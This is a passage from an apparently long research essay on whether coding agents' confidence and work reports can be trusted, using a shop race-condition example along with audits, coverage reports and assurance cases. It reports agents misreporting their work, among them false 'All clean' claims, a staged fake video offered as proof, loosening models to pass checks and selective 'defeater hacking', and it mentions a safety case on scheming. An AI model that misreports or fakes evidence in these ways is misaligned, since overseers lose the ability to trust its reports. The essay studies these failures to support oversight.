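FutureSearch's agent also made the best forecasts, but the company acknowledges it hasn't shown that these habits were the reason. The company has a product to promote, and its agent organises its reasoning under headings for and against, which makes the habits easy for a grader to see. Another agent could think of the same objections but write little about them.

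Considering wildcards is the habit closest to looking for unknown unknowns, but even the best agent rarely gave them much weight. Most of its self-criticism listed specific ways the forecast could fail. In the shop example, a coding agent that criticized its work this way might ask how the stock function could go wrong in its first week. A natural answer would be two customers buying at once.

### Finding races when told to look

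Models can be very good at finding concurrency faults when asked. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether each of 100 short C programs contained a data race. Half of the programs had one. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same memory location at the same time, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing protects the access.

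| Model | Races found | Race-free programs correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 97.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.0% | 97.0% |

Nearly all the models were good at clearing sound programs, but how informative a "no race" verdict was varied widely by model. If the shop's 20% prior applied to these programs, that verdict from Opus 4.7 would lower the risk of a race to about 0.9%, while the same verdict from Qwen3-Coder-30B would lower it only to 14%. The Qwen model found no races in programs longer than 100 lines, though the test included few programs of that length with races.

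The shop's fault comes from what happens between reads and writes. The database protects each single read and write, so the fault isn't a data race in this strict sense. *Mizzle* (2026) presents a method for proving that a concurrent program has a bug, and tests it with Claude Opus 5.5 on both kinds of fault, using 34 small programs with data races and 23 data structures with deliberately inserted bugs. In the data structures, overlapping operations can produce a result that would be impossible if they ran one at a time in any order, such as two sales of a single item. The model found and proved the bug in every run, with three runs per program. ThreadSanitizer, a standard tool that checks a program as it runs, missed three of the 34 data races in 100 runs of each program.

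The prompt had told the model that each program contained a bug, but not where. The researchers call this a framing bias and say the experiment doesn't measure how well models find unknown bugs. They also had an agent search Saturn, an open-source library, for bugs that occur when operations overlap, with no guarantee that there were any. It found two that nobody had reported. Even a script written to trigger one of them succeeded only about once in 20,000 runs. But the agent knew what kind of bug to look for, and nobody knows how many it missed.

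Faults in a running system are harder to diagnose because the code alone often doesn't show what happened. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* follows an agent through eight incidents in a company's messaging system. Five of them depended on concurrency, and in all five the agent's first diagnosis was wrong. In one, measurements refuted six of its explanations. Of the other three, it fixed two at the first attempt and treated only the symptom of the third. The wrong explanations fitted the evidence the agent had, but it couldn't see which locks the live database was holding. An open-weights DeepSeek model handled most of the work, so stronger models might have needed fewer attempts, though they would have lacked the same evidence.

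Records of known problems are weak evidence of how common concurrency faults are. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) sorted problems from repository histories, conversations with AI tools and interviews with developers. It counted 201 build and similar errors but only seven concurrency problems, under 1% of all the problems it sorted. Build errors appear within seconds, but a race condition can go unnoticed in working code for years, so some may be missing from the record because nobody has found them.

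### Overconfidence and unconsidered risks

An agent may be overconfident in general, or it may be confident in a particular piece of code because it never considered a certain risk. Most of these measurements concern general overconfidence. They show that agents' stated confidence exceeds their success rate, which would happen if agents overlooked faults, noticed faults but dismissed them, or inflated every estimate by the same amount.

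SWE-bench Pro counts a patch as a success when it passes the tests. If those tests send only one purchase at a time, the shop's stock function passes, and the agent's 95% is recorded as an accurate prediction. Such a benchmark can measure confidence about faults that its tests catch, but it misses the latent defects that matter here.

A few results bear on the narrower claim. In the OpenLibrary case, one reviewer found a specific fault that another missed, and their estimates differed by 60 points. The larger drops on failed patches for Gemini and Claude are also consistent with the claim, as is Kalumin and Deshpande's earlier finding that models wrote no checks for database rules the prompt left out.

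The most direct evidence comes from the races that models missed in the study by Bayer and colleagues. They had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the errors behind 205 wrong "no race" verdicts, pooled from all 14 models. In 106, the model never considered the order of events that causes the race. In 72, it described the problem and then argued that it didn't matter. The other 27 contained a mistake in reasoning.

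Even when asked about races, the models had seen the fault in about a third of the cases they got wrong. In a test of memory faults, for example, one model worked out that a program writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte space but called this acceptable because it wouldn't cause a crash. A reminder to check for the fault would not have helped that model, because it had already found it. Weaker models made most of the errors, and the proportions might be quite different for agents that haven't been asked about races.

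Anchoring is a serious rival explanation. An agent that has seen or written a plausible patch may look for reasons to approve it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* similarly proposes that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it. The qutebrowser case fits the anchoring explanation well. But the estimates made before the work were about as high as those made afterward, and anchoring on a patch can't explain overconfidence before any patch exists.

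Training could also make models confident regardless of the task. OpenAI's confession researchers pointed out that ordinary training can reward a confident guess more than an admission of ignorance. Gemini's average confidence of 99% before it had started work looks like a habit learned this way. Such confidence is probably more than a manner of speaking, because in the contract experiment the models accepted or declined work roughly as a rational agent with their stated confidence would.

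Asking about one class of risk doesn't remove the problem either. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), three older or smaller models were asked how likely their code was to be secure, and they still overestimated it. Security covers hundreds of different faults, so a model can assess security in general without considering the particular fault in its code.

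*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found that models are more overconfident in rare programming languages, and that less competent models are more overconfident overall. These findings fit the narrower claim and the others equally well. An agent working in an unfamiliar language would overlook more risks, but an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task would also be most overconfident where it fails most often.

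### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies isolates the effect of an unconsidered risk, but existing tools could. Researchers could have an agent write several hundred functions like the shop's and use a controlled scheduler to establish which ones contain a race. After each function, they would ask the agent how confident it is. They would then make several copies of the finished session, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did to study time estimates, and add one question to each copy before asking about confidence again.

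One copy would get a question about an irrelevant risk, such as very long customer names. Another would get the relevant one: what happens if two customers buy at the same moment? Neither question should imply that anything is wrong. At first the agent should have no chance to run more tests, so that any change comes from what it now has in mind. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

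| Question added | Average confidence in racy functions | Average confidence in safe functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Very long names | 85% | 85% |
| Two customers at once | 30% | 80% |

The question about names lowers the agent's confidence by 5 points for every function, which is the effect of being questioned at all. The question about customers lowers it by another 5 points for the safe functions and another 55 for the racy ones. That 50-point difference would be strong evidence that the earlier confidence depended on not having thought of the race. If the agent were confident out of habit, its confidence in the racy functions would have stayed closer to 85% instead of falling to 30%.

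Anchoring could also keep the figure high, since an agent attached to its own code might consider the race condition and explain it away. To detect that, the researchers could put the same question to an agent that hadn't written the function. They would also need to search the original agent's reasoning for any mention of simultaneous requests and exclude the cases where it had already thought of them.

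Another copy of the agent could get only the general instruction to find problems. If that instruction lowered its confidence in the functions with race conditions as much as the question about two customers did, the agent could think of the risk without anyone naming it. If it lowered confidence in every function equally, as it did for GPT-5.2-Codex, someone would have to name the risk.

The study would have to be larger than the existing ones. Statistical intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making them half as wide as those in the study by Kaddour and colleagues would take about 400 tasks per model. The study would also need to include several kinds of fault, because an agent that overlooks simultaneous customers may be very careful about server crashes.

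## What to ask of a self-report and how to rely on it

Suppose the shop has grown into a company whose coding agent delivers 1,000 changes. The agent marks 200 of them as doubtful, and 60 of those (30%) are faulty. It marks the other 800 as safe, and 40 of those (5%) are faulty. The company has time to review 200 changes, so it reviews the doubtful ones.

### The changes nobody reviews

The reviewers can find at most 60 of the 100 faulty changes, but reviewing 200 changes at random would find only about 20. The agent's labels have an AUROC of about 0.72, higher than any that Kaddour and colleagues measured. Nearly a third of the changes the reviewers open are faulty, so they have good reason to think the labels work.

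The other 40 faulty changes don't appear in the review records. The records would look the same if the safe group contained 10 faulty changes or 200. The company therefore can't work out that its method catches 60% of the faults, because it doesn't know the total. Customers may eventually report some of the 40, but a defect can stay hidden for years.

Image classifiers have the same problem. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) uses the term "unknown unknowns" for a classifier's confident mistakes, such as labelling a white dog as a cat. The paper points out that confidence scores usually don't help find these mistakes, so the search needs feedback from a source that knows the right answers. A human reviewer can be that source for code, but only if somebody gives them changes the agent was sure about.

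### A random audit

If the company also reviews 80 of the safe changes, chosen at random, it can expect to find about 4 more faulty ones. That adds little to the 60, but it lets the company estimate how many of the 800 safe changes are faulty. Four out of 80 is 5%, which suggests about 40. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 100, but the company had no estimate before. If 40 of the 800 are faulty, a random sample of 80 has less than a 2% chance of including none of them.

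The reviewers can also learn from the faults. If three of the four are race conditions, the reviewers know what the agent tends to overlook and can search the remaining 720 safe changes for more of them.

Reviewers have to pick the changes at random. If they pick the ones that look suspicious, they may find more faults, but they can't use the result to estimate how many remain.

If the company can't add reviews, an audit can greatly reduce the number of faulty changes it finds. If it moved 80 of its 200 reviews to the safe group, it would find about 40 faulty changes instead of 60. If it audited only 20 safe changes per batch, it would find about five fewer faulty changes in each batch. After four batches it would have the same sample of 80, provided that the agent and the kind of work hadn't changed.

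### An auditor with the same blind spot

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault. Suppose all 40 faults are races and the auditor tests each function with one purchase at a time. The auditor finds no faults, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 30 faulty changes among the 800. But the auditor would have found none even if all 800 changes contained a race, so the company has learned nothing about races, though it may believe it has. An auditor who recognises half the faults would find about two and estimate a total of 20 instead of 40.

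A second AI model can easily be an auditor of this kind, because models tend to miss the same faults. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues gave eight leading models 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a security flaw into software such as Firefox or OpenSSL. The four best models each found about three-quarters of the flaws. If their misses had been independent, all four would have missed only about one flaw in common. Yet all eight models missed the same 23. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a similar overlap among five models that reviewed 150 code samples. None of the five found anything in 19 of the samples.

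### A report of coverage

A single confidence figure gives an auditor no help in choosing a different method from the agent's. A report of coverage does, because it describes which parts of the code and which kinds of fault the agent examined, and how. For the stock function, the agent could replace its "95%" with this:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Code | The function that sells one item, in the version delivered today |
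| Tests | With 5 in stock, sold one and found 4 left. With 0 in stock, tried to sell one and got a refusal |
| Conditions | Local test database, one request at a time |
| Other checks | None |
| Confidence | 95% for sales under these conditions, no estimate for other conditions |

The agent can write this report without thinking of simultaneous customers, because it only has to list everything it did. A database engineer who reads the list will see that nobody tested two purchases at once. The agent doesn't need to realise that "one request at a time" matters, because a program can copy the test conditions from the log.

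*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar level of detail. It suggests that an agent claiming something works should name the version, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim, and what remains unverified. In one case, an agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A better report would have given the test result and added that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

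A useful report lists the files the agent read and the kinds of fault it looked for in each one. In 68% of the misses in the security benchmark, the model had commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. A statement like "I reviewed the checkout file" would have been true in those cases, but the reader would have learned almost nothing about the flaw from it.

Agents might respond to a demand for more openness by adding a disclaimer such as "this code may contain errors" to everything. That disclaimer would carry no information. If one function in ten is faulty and every function has the disclaimer, a function with it still has a 10% chance of being faulty. By contrast, "one request at a time" is informative because the agent would leave it out of the report on a function it had tested with simultaneous purchases.

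Excessive caution can also hide real work. One agent in the study by Yang, He and colleagues claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but the tooltip did not appear on one of them, a chart button. Withdrawing the whole claim would have removed the error, but also the information about the other six places. The researchers therefore suggest grading an overstated report, an accurate one and an overcautious one on the same work, to check that the grading system gives the accurate one the highest score.

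### What a checklist adds

The coverage report relies on a reader who can spot the gap, and the shop's owner isn't a programmer. A database engineer can help by writing a fixed list of questions for every function that changes stored data. The agent has to answer each one, and "not checked" is an acceptable answer:

| Question | Answer for the stock function |
|---|---|
| What happens when there is nothing left to sell? | Tested: the function refuses the sale |
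| What happens if two requests arrive at once? | Not checked |
| What happens if the server stops between two steps? | Not checked |
| What happens if a customer sends the same request twice? | Not checked |
| How many requests does the live server handle at a time? | Unknown |

The race condition is now a known unknown, even though the agent has run no new tests. The owner can ask for a test, and the agent may notice the missing lock while it answers.

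A general prompt to find bugs or list unknowns can bring up only what the agent can retrieve. A checklist also includes what its author knows. For example, if the agent wrongly believes that a shop's server handles one request at a time, a question on the checklist might lead it to look up the setting and find the mistake.

The list still omits whatever its author didn't think of. Perhaps a spreadsheet that the warehouse imports every night overwrites the stock figures and erases any sales made since the spreadsheet was prepared. None of the five questions mentions this, so the agent could answer all of them correctly and the shop would still sell items it doesn't have.

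It is also unclear how much a detailed checklist adds to a simple reminder. Braz and colleagues tested both on human code reviewers in *Less is More* (2022). According to a summary in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023), telling reviewers to concentrate on security greatly increased their chance of finding security defects, but also giving them a checklist didn't increase it further. A checklist could still show the owner which questions the agent didn't answer.

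An agent can give a complete list of the checks it ran, but a list of the risks it didn't check, such as a leap second or a failing memory chip, would never end. Somebody has to decide which of those risks are worth asking about. If a race condition has a 20% chance of being present and would cost the shop $5,000, the expected loss is $1,000, which easily justifies an hour of testing. A leap-second fault with a one in 10,000 chance and the same cost has an expected loss of 50 cents, so nobody needs to ask about it. These numbers are invented, and real estimates would be rough, but rough estimates are enough to separate these two cases.

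### Comparing the report with the log

A coverage report can be wrong. Yang, He and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real coding sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved.

Many of these claims were based on some real work. One agent ran a code checker but filtered its output down to a line showing that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later run found an error. Another agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested an older version. A reader who sees the full output or the version number next to the claim can catch errors like these.

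A model's admissions of incomplete work seem to need less checking than its claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared the final reports of agents that had built or improved other agents with records of what the agents did. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that readers can accept "not checked" in a coverage report and need to verify "tested" against the log.

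If the log records when each request started and finished, it can also show that a test was weak, such as the one with fifty pairs of purchases that never overlapped.

Software can do part of this comparison. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the errors they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%. But the detector compares claims with records, so the original coverage report on the stock function would pass, because every line of it is true and the race appears in neither the report nor the log.

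The agent shouldn't be the only source of the evidence. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) argues that if one agent writes the code, creates the tests, summarises the results and certifies that they are sufficient, its evidence is a polished form of self-attestation. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, an engineer describes asking an agent which change had introduced a bug and then asking it for proof. The agent produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When the engineer tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he discovered that the agent had staged the video in an artificial browser environment. A test service that the agent couldn't modify would have made faking the proof much harder.

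### Tools and reviewers with other methods

Tools can find faults that the agent never considered, because they apply the same rule to all the code they examine. But each tool detects only certain kinds of fault, and a clean result means little unless the reader knows which kinds.

ThreadSanitizer, for example, checks for data races in a program's own memory, as *XRust* (2026) explains. The shop's function would probably pass this check even during simultaneous purchases, because the shared stock figure is in the database, which ThreadSanitizer doesn't check. The line "ThreadSanitizer found no races" in the coverage report could be accurate even though the function would still sell the last item twice.

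To use a model checker, an engineer or an agent describes the system as a set of possible steps and states a rule that must always hold. The checker then looks for any order of steps that breaks the rule. TLC, the checker for the specification language TLA+, examines every reachable state of a finite model, according to *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026). Unlike ordinary tests, it therefore doesn't depend on lucky timing. In a model of the shop with one item and two customers, it would find the double sale in six steps.

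Whether TLC finds the race depends on the rule and the model. It would find the race with the rule "the number of sales never exceeds the original stock". With the rule "the stock figure never falls below zero", it would examine every state and find nothing wrong, because both requests write 0. It would also miss the race if the model treated a whole sale as a single step, because no other request could then come between the read and the write.

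Writing these formal models used to take experts months, but agents can now do much of it. *Specula* (Cheng, Su et al., 2026) describes a system in which agents read a program's code, work out the rules it should obey, write the TLA+ model and run the model checker. The system found 249 bugs in 48 systems, including widely used software such as MongoDB. Model checking revealed 200 of them, and the agents found the rest while reading and modelling the code. Each full run took about 1.4 to 10 hours.

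Cheng and colleagues warn that agents left to themselves often oversimplify concurrency or leave important behaviour out of their models. Specula therefore records what the real program does and checks that the model allows it. An agent can cheat by loosening the model until every recording fits, so Specula also checks that the model satisfies the rules. Recordings can also be too narrow to expose an oversimplified model. If every recording of the shop's function contained only one purchase at a time, a model that treated each sale as a single step could fit them all.

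Random testing is another alternative to asking a model for its opinion. The engineer who received the staged video found that running programs on many generated inputs usually revealed more bugs than asking a model to look for them, with fewer false alarms. Agents could write the input generators, but without direction they missed basic cases that a person would have covered even in a hurry. He hasn't found a way to run this testing well without outside feedback, such as occasional human input or problems reported by users.

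A different reviewer can also help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that one model had produced. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so that model may simply have been the better reviewer. A weaker outside model did no better than the original one.

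All of Song's reviewers worked by reading. For the shop, methods other than reading might be more useful. An engineer could run overlapping purchases with a controlled scheduler, and a warehouse worker could compare paid orders with the items on the shelf.

### Recording the doubts that remain

After all these checks, the shop will still have some unresolved doubts. Safety engineers have long had to record such doubts. For systems such as aircraft and medical devices, they write an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. They call a reason to doubt the argument a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a method in which engineers search systematically for defeaters and record how they responded to each one. Somebody must explicitly assess and accept the risk from any doubts that remain.

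*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording defeaters. The form covers the claim in doubt, the reason for the doubt, the conditions that would trigger the problem, any remedy, the risk that remains and the defeater's status, such as open, mitigated or residual. The researchers found that several defeaters in the literature were too vague to be useful, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work". They have tried the cards on a drone and a molecular device but have not yet tested them with users.

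In the shop example, one card would list a doubt about the claim that the function never sells more items than are in stock: "unless two customers buy the last one at once". The card stays open until the agent adds a lock and somebody tests it with overlapping purchases. Another card might cover a server crash halfway through a sale. If the owner decides that crashes are rare and that staff can correct the orders by hand, that doubt becomes residual, and the card records who accepted it and why.

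Scoring these records by how many of the listed doubts were resolved rewards an agent for leaving out difficult ones. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of resolved defeaters alongside the total. An agent that listed three easy doubts and resolved them would score 3 out of 3. If it then thought of the race, its score would fall to 3 out of 4, although the function hadn't changed and the report had become more useful. Gohar and colleagues call selective reporting of doubts "defeater hacking" and acknowledge that their cards don't prevent it.

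In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, a reader would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. The researchers doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in claims about novel attacks.

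AI developers don't always explain why they accept their remaining doubts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or secretly pursue its own goals. DeepMind had itself identified several defeaters, or ways the argument could fail, but didn't quantify the risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers recommend that outsiders decide which parts of a case are weakest before reading the developer's assessment. The shop's reviewer could do the same by writing down a few worries about the stock function before opening the agent's report, to avoid being limited to the agent's list.

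Nobody can write a specific card for a risk nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" in a checklist for AI safety cases, and ask whether the developers have acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable. A developer could tick that box every time, which would make it another blanket disclaimer. Their example of a good answer is more useful because it includes a plan to monitor for unforeseen risks. But they point out that this is circular, because the monitoring may also fail to detect something new, and assessing that risk means assessing a danger nobody can describe. They suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the system can withstand problems whose cause nobody foresaw.

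The shop can do this cheaply with a program that compares sales with deliveries and stock every night. The program can catch a double sale whether the cause was a race condition, a crash or the nightly spreadsheet. The owner could then refund the customer before warehouse staff discover the problem.

A record of doubts also has to change with the system. Dykstra recommends linking each known gap to a particular claim, a responsible person and a response, and warns that the record will itself be incomplete. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of its dependencies, so that a change to one dependency cancels only the evidence it affects. Nobody has yet tested whether this leads to better decisions. The shop owner's acceptance of the crash risk depends on having few enough orders for staff to correct by hand, so somebody should reopen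 that card if the shop starts selling concert tickets.
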